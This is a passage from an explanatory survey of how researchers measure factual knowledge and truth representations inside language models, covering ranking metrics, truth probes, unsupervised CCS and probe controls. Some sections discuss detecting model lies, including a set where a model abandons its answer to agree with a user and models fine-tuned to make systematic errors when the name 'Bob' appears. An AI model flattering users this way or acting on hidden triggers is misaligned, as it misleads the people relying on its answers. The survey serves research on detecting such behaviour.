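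This is good evidence that subject activations carry information about answers, but weaker evidence about any particular fact, because the map learns from the correct answers for other subjects and may pick up regularities that let it guess. In Llama 3.1 8B, the map ranked the right token first for 86% of the questions about which languages a person speaks but only 35% of those about birthplaces, and a name is a much better clue to a language than to a town. The MRR for people was already 0.44 at layer 0, where the network has only looked up the tokens of the name.

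### K and K*

Gekhman and colleagues turned ranking into a definition of knowledge that applies to one fact at a time. For a fact such as (France, capital, Paris), it works as follows:

1. Collect the correct answers, including paraphrases such as "the city of Paris".
2. Collect plausible wrong answers of the same type, here other cities.
3. Choose a scoring method *S* that uses the model to give every answer a number.
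4. Form every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and count the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score.

K = (pairs with *S*(correct) > *S*(wrong)) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question, but the study used only one phrasing per question to save computation. A tie counts as a failure. K* is a stricter measure that equals 1 if K is 1, and 0 otherwise.

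K resembles AUC but compares only answers to the same question. The four invented truth scores (2.0 for Paris, −1.5 for Lyon, −0.5 for Canberra and 0.5 for Sydney) had an AUC of 0.75, partly because Canberra scores above Lyon, a comparison that doesn't test knowledge of either country's capital. K is 1 for France and 0 for Australia. Adding 3 to both Australian scores would change the AUC to 0.5 but leave both values of K unchanged. K is therefore better than AUC for testing a single fact.

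In this framework, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal scoring method gives a higher average K than any external one. External methods may use only the model's token probabilities. The study tested three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when shown it. The internal method was a linear probe on the model's activations.

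The test set had about 1,700 questions for each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions covered four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because their answers are hard to guess, and left out capitals because there are only about 200. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it hadn't come up, and had another language model judge which answers were correct.

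A probe may simply follow the model's own answer probabilities, so the researchers trained theirs to separate correct answers from mistakes the same model had made. The 2,000 training questions did not overlap with the test questions.

The probe had a higher average K than every external method for all twelve combinations of model and relation. Its K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, which suggests that these models recognise correct answers better than they produce them.

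The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probe learned from labelled examples while the external methods got no training. Strictly, the definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external method, and the study tried only three. A better prompt for P(True) might close part of the gap. The researchers also did not look for the best internal method, and a better one might widen the gap.

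For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. In 7% of all questions, the probe did this even though the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Sampling many answers and keeping the best helps less when the correct answer is missing from the sample. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

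### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

The four scoring methods can disagree about one fact, as they do on the question about the Volvo B58, the bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores for six answers to that question.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
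| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but below "BMW", so three of its pairs are in the correct order. "Volvo Buses" ranks last and adds none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length puts "BMW Group" (0.114) just above "Volvo" (0.110), and K drops to 2/8.

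P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", but ties it with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. It ranks "Volvo" above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", so five of the eight pairs are correct. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8 and K* is 1.

Gekhman and colleagues treat this as a fact that the model encodes but doesn't express. However, the question contains the word "Volvo", so a probe that favoured answers repeating a word from the question would also get 8/8. BEAR's filter for names that reveal the answer would probably have removed this question. The average gap across 1,700 questions doesn't depend on this one, but the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks that the model encodes this fact about the bus.

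### Rank and similarity on the same facts

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) measured both rank and cosine similarity at every layer for the same facts, so the two can be compared directly. They wanted to learn why a model can answer a question correctly in English but wrongly in another language. Their dataset has 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and they tested LLaMA2 7B and BLOOM 560M on the languages each supports.

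They used vocabulary projection to track the rank of the correct answer in the question's language and the rank of its English equivalent. To measure similarity, they compared the final-token activations for pairs of prompts in two languages. The two prompts expressed the same fact (the capital of Canada in both languages), the same relation with different answers (the capitals of Canada and Spain), or different relations (Canada's capital and Spain's official language). In LLaMA2, the results changed in stages.

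| Layers | Cosine similarity | Rank of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 to 12 | High for the same relation, even when the answers differ | Still poor in both languages |
| About 12 to 28 | High only for the same fact | Improves in both languages |
| After 28 | Falls even for the same fact | Keeps improving in the question's language, worsens in English |

Between layers 9 and 12, the prompts about Canada and Spain were almost as similar as two prompts about Canada. A researcher who had compared only the Canadian prompts might have concluded from their high similarity that the model represented Ottawa as the capital in both languages, but the ranks show that no answer was readable yet. The similarity did show that the model already represented which relation the question was about, which the ranks did not show.

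The difference between ranking answers and measuring cosine similarity matters most when the model gets the answer wrong. When LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its leading answer in the middle layers was "Ottawa" in English, but it output the Chinese for "Toronto". Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their averages, with the correct answer rising in the middle layers and a wrong answer in the question's language overtaking it near the end. Cosine similarity can show that the activations for two languages become less similar in the last layers, but it can't show that one answer has replaced another.

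They also tested whether the information in the earlier layers was usable. They fitted a linear map that skips the last few layers, using only questions the models answered correctly, and then applied it to the whole dataset. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 76% for LLaMA2 and from 43% to 52% for BLOOM. At least some of the errors therefore seem to arise in the last few layers, after the model has found the right answer.

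Both measures were affected by things unrelated to facts. The prompts all ended in "The answer is:" or a translation of it, and LLaMA2 usually treated the colon as a separate token. The shared colon raised the similarity in the early layers, except for Japanese and Chinese, which use a different colon. Ranks based on an answer's first token can also be misleading. In Chinese, "South America" and "Antarctica" begin with the same token, and BLOOM answered "South America" when "Antarctica" was correct. The LLaMA2 ranks are more reliable because, as Belrose and colleagues had shown, vocabulary projection is unreliable on BLOOM, including the 560-million-parameter version.

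### How the candidates decide the score

A rank means little without the list of candidates. If the only candidates for the Volvo B58 were "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would get K = 1 and there would be no hidden knowledge to find. If the candidates were "Volvo" and "BMW", only the probe would get K = 1.

Adding easy rivals raises K without any change in the model. Suppose we added 96 absurd answers, such as "teaspoon", and all of them scored below both correct answers. By plain probability, K would rise from 3/8 to 195/200, or 0.975, even though "BMW" would still be the most probable answer by far. K* would stay at 0, because "BMW" would still outscore both correct answers. A high rank over a whole vocabulary can mislead in the same way, because most of the vocabulary is as implausible as "teaspoon".

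Gekhman and colleagues sampled the wrong answers from the model itself, so the rivals are mistakes that the model is likely to make. But the list then differs between models, and a model whose mistakes are more plausible gets a harder test. It is therefore safer to compare K between methods on the same model than between models. BEAR uses the same candidates for every model, but they may be too easy for some.

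Luck can distort a result for one fact more than an average over thousands of facts. If a scoring method ordered two correct and four wrong answers at random, it would get a perfect result (K* = 1) about 7% of the time, because one of the 15 equally likely placements of the correct answers gives that result. Longer lists make a perfect result by pure luck less likely, but they do less to rule out educated guesses.

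In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how common such guesses are. They trained small language models on Wikipedia and counted how many sentences mentioned both the subject and the object of each BEAR fact. The models ranked the right answer first for 79% to 89% of the facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and for 26% to 33% of the rest. The curve they fitted to these results implies a 12% chance of success on a fact with no matching sentence, well above the 4.7% from random guessing. Christoph and colleagues suggest that their count missed some mentions, or that the models inferred answers from related facts. We therefore can't tell from a high rank alone whether a model stored a fact or inferred it.

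K* is also sensitive to labeling errors. If the judge had wrongly marked "BMW" as a correct manufacturer of the Volvo B58, the probe's K would fall from 1 to 7/9 and K* from 1 to 0. An error can also turn a K* of 0 into a 1 if it removes the only wrong answer that ranked above a correct one. The judge in the study was right more than 99% of the time, but that figure overstates its reliability because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. On questions about manufacturers, about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues use K as their main measure and K* only for claims about complete knowledge.

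### A winner without a margin

Even with good candidates and perfect labels, a rank doesn't show how much more probable the network makes the top answer than its rivals. In the Uganda example, the gap between Kampala and Bandar Seri Begawan is 0.9. If we treat the scores as natural logarithms of probabilities and normalise over the four statements, Kampala gets about 65% and Bandar Seri Begawan 26%. If the gap between Kampala and its nearest rival were 9, Kampala would get more than 99.9%, but its rank would be the same.

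A misplaced threshold can also make knowledge look absent when the ranking is right. For the Volvo B58, the probe gave its highest score, only 0.465, to "Volvo Buses". A threshold of 0.5 would therefore have classified all six answers as wrong, including the two the probe ranked first. K avoids this mistake because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Identifying a false belief requires the scores as well as their ranking. A language model asked for the capital of an invented country will still give some city the highest score, and a rank measure will record a top answer just as it does for France. When a wrong answer ranks first, the model may firmly represent it as true, or it may represent no answer as true and score one guess slightly above the others. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to look at the scores and decide how high one must be to count as belief.

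## Truth probes that score one statement at a time

A truth probe scores a statement by itself, without comparing it to rival answers. It takes the network's activation for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and returns a number, which should be high if the network represents the statement as true. Finding false beliefs requires such a score, because a ranking of answers can't distinguish a firm error from a weak guess. Truth probes do well on plain statements about familiar facts. They are less reliable when the wording changes, and the usual way of training them makes a network's errors harder to find.

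### Building a probe

A truth probe is an ordinary probe that researchers fit to a network's activations on roughly equal numbers of statements labelled true and false. To score a new statement, they apply the probe to its activation at the same token position and layer.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made false statements by swapping entries in tables of facts, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Because the true and false statements share a format, the probe can't separate them by sentence structure.

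Most researchers use the last token, which draws on the whole statement. To test this choice, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked a model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Only replacements at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt moved the answer towards "TRUE". A judgement about the whole statement most plausibly sits at the end of the statement, so they read the activations at its full stop. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, with all the statements ending in "China" together.

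### Two ways to set the weights

Logistic regression, the most common classifier, turns the weighted sum of an activation *h* into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 2 becomes a probability *p* of 0.88, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.62. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log *p* over true statements and −log(1 − *p*) over false ones, which penalises confident mistakes most.

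The difference-of-means method needs no such search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the vector between them:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, score = θ · *h*

The four invented activations used earlier were (10, 1) for Paris, (10, −1) for Lyon, (2, 1) for Canberra and (2, −1) for Sydney. The true statements average (6, 1) and the false ones average (6, −1), so θ is (0, 2). Because the topic cancels out, the probe separates true from false in both countries, which cosine similarity to the known truths failed to do. The cancellation depends on balanced data. If the probe were trained only on the Paris and Sydney statements, θ would be (8, 2), and the false Lyon statement would score 78, while the true Canberra statement would score 18.

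Marks and Tegmark point out that the best direction for classifying statements may differ from the direction along which the network stores truth. Suppose the first number in an activation is 3 or −3, depending on how formal the wording is, and the second is that same number plus 1 if the statement is true or minus 1 if it is false.

| Statement | Activation | Difference of means, (0, 2) | Logistic regression, (−1, 1) |
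|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 4) | 8 | 1 |
| True, informal | (−3, −2) | −4 | 1 |
| False, formal | (3, 2) | 4 | −1 |
| False, informal | (−3, −4) | −8 | −1 |

Logistic regression subtracts the formality and classifies all four statements correctly, while difference of means misclassifies two. But adding (0, 2) to the false formal activation gives the true formal one. Adding (−1, 1) is enough to reverse the logistic classification, but it gives (2, 3), which none of the statements produces. Logistic regression is therefore better here for detecting whether a statement is true, and difference of means is better for changing an activation from false to true. When the new statements resemble the training ones, Marks and Tegmark correct θ for overlaps like the one between truth and formality by multiplying it by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix.

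### One probe on single facts

Azaria and Mitchell expected a network trained only to predict text to represent truth, because a correction is more likely to follow a false sentence, such as "The sun orbits the Earth", than a true one. Knowing which sentences are false therefore helps prediction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues later reproduced this effect in a one-layer network, using data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

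Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on 6,084 statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and companies. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B. For LLaMA 2, it ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. When prompted with a few worked examples, OPT itself judged about 54% of the statements correctly. Because OPT could barely do the task this way, the comparison doesn't show that a probe beats asking a capable model.

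They also published the probe's scores for some individual statements, of which these are the most useful.

| Statement | True? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | yes | 0.988 |
| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | no | 0.0001 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | yes | 0.047 |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player | yes | 0.711 |
| Jennifer Aniston is an actress | yes | 0.999 |
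| Jennifer Aniston is not an actress | no | 0.083 |
| The Earth is flat | no | 0.034 |
| The world is round and rotates | yes | 0.619 |

The probe scores the plain statements correctly, and a misspelt name lowers the score without reversing the classification. The misconception that the Earth is flat also gets a low score, although OPT gives that sentence about 18,000 times the probability of the one saying the Earth is round. The probe evidently measures something other than how likely the text is.

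The probe gives the paraphrase a very low score. "Basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player, and OPT may not have learned it. If it hasn't, the low score could accurately reflect that OPT doesn't represent the statement as true. We can't tell from the score alone whether the fault is in the probe or in the network.

The probe correctly gives the negated sentence a low score, but this is weak evidence that it handles negation, because the only other negated sentence in the published list, "Humans don't need water", is also false. A probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would do equally well on both.

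### What happens when a statement contains "not"

The earlier tests lacked true negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers whose four standards for belief appeared earlier, had already tested these in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt the probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and turned sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". This produced the fall in accuracy already described.

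| Layer (of 60) | Plain science facts | Negated facts, probe trained on plain statements | Negated facts, after adding negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the scores were partly reversed. For the last column, the training data included the plain version of every negated fact in the test, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth only in plain sentences.

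*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation. Truth affects an activation along two directions. One is general, and the other changes sign when the sentence contains "not". Suppose truth adds an amount *g* along the general direction and *q* along the polarity direction, with the two perpendicular:

| Statement | General | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | *g* | *q* |
| Plain, false | −*g* | −*q* |
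| Negated, true | *g* | −*q* |
| Negated, false | −*g* | *q* |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the plain statements has the weights (2*g*, 2*q*). It gives a true negated statement the score 2*g*² − 2*q*², which is negative whenever *q* is larger than *g*. In that case, the probe misclassifies every negated statement, even though it classifies every plain one correctly.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the sizes of the two effects change with depth. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, the polarity direction explains about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 0.10. At layer 12 each explains about 0.33, and in the middle layers the general direction explains more. By the formula, a probe trained on plain statements should therefore reverse the labels of negated statements in early layers, perform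 at chance on them around layer 12, and classify them correctly after that. The paper's logistic probes roughly followed this pattern. Between layers 4 and 10, they were almost perfect on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and had an AUC close to 0 on the negated versions. By the middle layers they classified both kinds well.

This makes the negation failures seem less like proof that networks lack a general representation of truth. *Truth is Universal* trained on both affirmative and negated statements, separated the two directions, and reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. Its summary for a general audience reports the same two-dimensional pattern in LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Gemma. But Levinstein and Herrmann read late layers and added negated training examples, and their probes still failed, so the choice of layer can't explain every failure.

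### Pushing a statement along the truth direction

Accuracy shows only that a fact is decodable. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes' directions affect the output of LLaMA 2. They gave the model Spanish vocabulary statements, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and had it complete "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE. Then they added the truth direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured

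effect = (change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)) / (normal gap between false and true statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it normally judges true ones, or the reverse.

| Probe trained on | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
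| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about the locations of cities changed the model's true-or-false judgments of statements about Spanish words, which is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for both topics. In the 13B model, directions found by difference of means changed these judgments far more than directions found by logistic regression, although the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

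The probe in the last row learned to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. It was a poor truth classifier, yet its direction still had a large effect on the verdicts. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because likely and true statements almost coincide in the Spanish data (correlation 0.95). A large effect on the output therefore doesn't establish that a direction encodes truth. They also say that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

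### Transfer to other topics and phrasings

Probes trained on one narrow kind of statement sometimes work on surprisingly different kinds. In the two larger LLaMA 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran a broader test on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each probe on one of five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. The transfer to fiction matters when measuring belief, because a high score can evidently mean that a statement is true in a story.

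The same probes did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55, on two sets of lies. In one, the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. On that set, a probe that detected only whether statements were true should have an AUC of 0, and one that detected only this kind of honesty should have an AUC of 1. Probes trained on all the sets together did well on every set. A probe that succeeds on the dishonesty set as well as the others can't be detecting the truth of the statement alone, though Ying and colleagues take this result to show that a general truth direction exists. Pushing activations along the general directions made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while pushing them along directions specific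 to one domain made it better.

The direction a probe finds also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new probe direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But low cosine similarity exaggerates the difference between two probes, because most of an activation's thousands of dimensions hardly vary and can't affect a classification. In Ying and colleagues' data, plain cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%.

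In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that earlier probes often fail on unfamiliar data, and they got better transfer by training on more varied data, drawn from more than 40 datasets. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of the original statements and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that the representations the probes read depend on superficial resemblance. These results are a reason to score several phrasings of a fact, including a negated one, before trusting any of the scores.

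### Labels record the truth, not the belief

Even a probe that transferred perfectly would have a problem with false beliefs. As noted earlier, the labels count a score of 0.5 for the Sydney statement as a mistake even if the network believes it. In logistic regression, each statement pushes its own score by an amount equal to

label − *p*

where the label is 1 for true and 0 for false. The Paris statement, with a score of 2, pushes upwards by 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. The Sydney statement pushes downwards by 0.62, about five times as hard. The network's errors are thus among the examples with the most influence on the probe. If the activations contain any cue that distinguishes popular mistakes from truths, training will use it to lower their scores.

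Difference of means is less affected by this pressure. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 for statements the network represents as true and −1 for those it represents as false, and the network is wrong about 10% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. The average entry is then 0.8 for the true statements and −0.8 for the false ones. The difference is 1.6, compared with 2 if the network made no mistakes, but its direction is the same, so the probe still gives the Sydney statement a high score. A cue that marked popular mistakes would also affect this probe, but only in proportion to the difference between its averages for true and false statements.

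Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can make excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes. Faulty labels cause a different error. Azaria and Mitchell's science statements include "Humans have five senses", which is commonly believed but not clearly true. Labelling it "true" would reward a probe for tracking common belief.

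Training only on facts that the network surely knows removes these conflicts but, as with the probe of Gekhman and colleagues, doesn't show whether the probe tracks truth or the network's belief. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies a similar ambiguity between the truth and the answer that a prompt prescribes. A probe fitted only on cases where the two match can't distinguish them, and it may fail where they differ even though the truth is still linearly recoverable from the activations.

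In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes track the correct answer or the model's answer when the two differ. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the two answers agree, and applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training ones. This is encouraging for detecting when a model's output differs from what it represents. It is less relevant to false beliefs, because these models still represented the correct answers when they made Bob's errors, and a model that has learned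 a falsehood as fact may not.

### Training without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a method that avoids labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS relies instead on the coherence condition that the probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

For each question, the researcher writes one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No". Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from the first kind and the average "No" activation from the second is meant to hide which answer the text contains. A linear probe then assigns probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ to the two versions, and training minimises

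loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Is Paris the capital of France? Yes" and 0.2 to the "No" version, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 here.

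Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels averaged 83.7%. When misleading examples in the prompt cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS stayed above 80%. Most questions in these datasets were about a supplied text, such as whether a film review was positive, so the results provide little evidence about facts that a network has stored.

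Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes were between 50% and 57% accurate on simple facts and their negations. The lowest possible score is 50%, because CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true" and the evaluation picks the better one. The loss was still very low. At one layer, the average probability was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages had failed to hide. These probes had a hidden layer, which makes it easier to separate the sentences by negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann report similar accuracy for the other versions they tried.

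The deeper objection, as with coherence in general, is that many features besides truth satisfy the condition. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a general version in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no feature *f* of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output *p*⁺ = *f* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *f*. The first term of the loss is then [*f* − *f*]² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore reaches the minimum loss even if *f* is unrelated to the answers.

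The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a probe, or that a linear one could express it, but experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that training sometimes does find one. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt reported what a character called Alice thought of each review, the probes learned Alice's opinion. CCS seems to find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be truth.

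*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises activations within groups of similar ones to remove such distractions. This can remove the feature representing Alice's opinion, but the next most prominent feature may not be truth either.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, a paper at the AAAI conference, keep the CCS probe and add a check on it. They take a harmless statement and a harmful opposite, append "Yes" and "No" to each, and compare the four scores. Write *a* and *b* for the harmless statement with "Yes" and "No", and *c* and *d* for the harmful one. Then

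contradiction index = *ac* + *bd*

polar consistency = ½[(*a* − *d*)² + (*b* − *c*)²] × sign(*a* − *c*) × sign(*d* − *b*)

The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency is close to 0 when accepting one goes with rejecting the other, and negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. These are their worked examples:

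| Pattern | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the harmless statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

In the larger models among the 16 tested, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed both measures much more than rephrasing did, which suggests that the measures respond to the meaning of the negation. The probes were often weak. Only 28% of the larger models' layers separated harmless from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, though Sadiekh and colleagues say that better accuracy wasn't their aim.

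Nobody in that study tested facts, but the formulas would apply to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", and would detect a probe that accepted both. As the first two rows show, a network that consistently rejected the claim that Canberra is the capital would score nearly the same as one that consistently accepted it. A measure of coherent belief should treat the two networks alike, but telling them apart requires knowing which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues describe a way to work this out from compound statements, but used the labels in their own evaluation.

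## What a probe may be reading instead of the fact

A probe can separate true statements from false ones without detecting whether the network represents them as true. CCS probes sometimes learned to detect an added word or a character's opinion instead, and probes trained with labels can make similar mistakes. A high score may mean only that the probe has memorised its labels. It may also reflect the wording of the statements, the model's general confidence, or how probable the model finds a particular answer. Researchers have developed controls for each of these explanations.

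### Memorising the task

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it may learn a pattern that the network itself doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this with meaningless labels. They were studying parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence to one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. In the control task, every word got a random category and kept it wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that gets them right has presumably memorised them. The measure is

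selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

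For a truth probe, a comparable control would give each country a random label and use it in both training and testing. For example, every statement about France might count as "true" and every statement about Australia as "false". Labelling each statement at random would be useless if the test statements were new, because no probe could beat 50% and selectivity would just be accuracy minus 50 percentage points.

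The control has to match the specific shortcut that a probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run of the model. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. The real probes' AUC is higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

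*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind control tasks. Its probing method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. One likely reason is that activations encode which word they belong to. When each word keeps the same random label, that information is enough to work out the label, so the control score partly reflects what the network encodes.

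A probe can be highly selective without reading truth. Suppose all the true statements in a dataset were longer than the false ones. A simple probe that detected only length would score perfectly on the real labels and poorly on random ones, so it would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property, but that claim is too strong when the property is truth.

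### Wording and plausibility

To check whether wording explains a probe's score, a researcher can train and test a classifier on the text alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, using n-grams, which are single words and short runs of words. On most datasets, the classifier scored close to chance. Marks and Tegmark had also trained their probes on one dataset and tested them on another, and the probes transferred much better than the classifier did on the same test. This is good evidence that surface wording doesn't explain their results.

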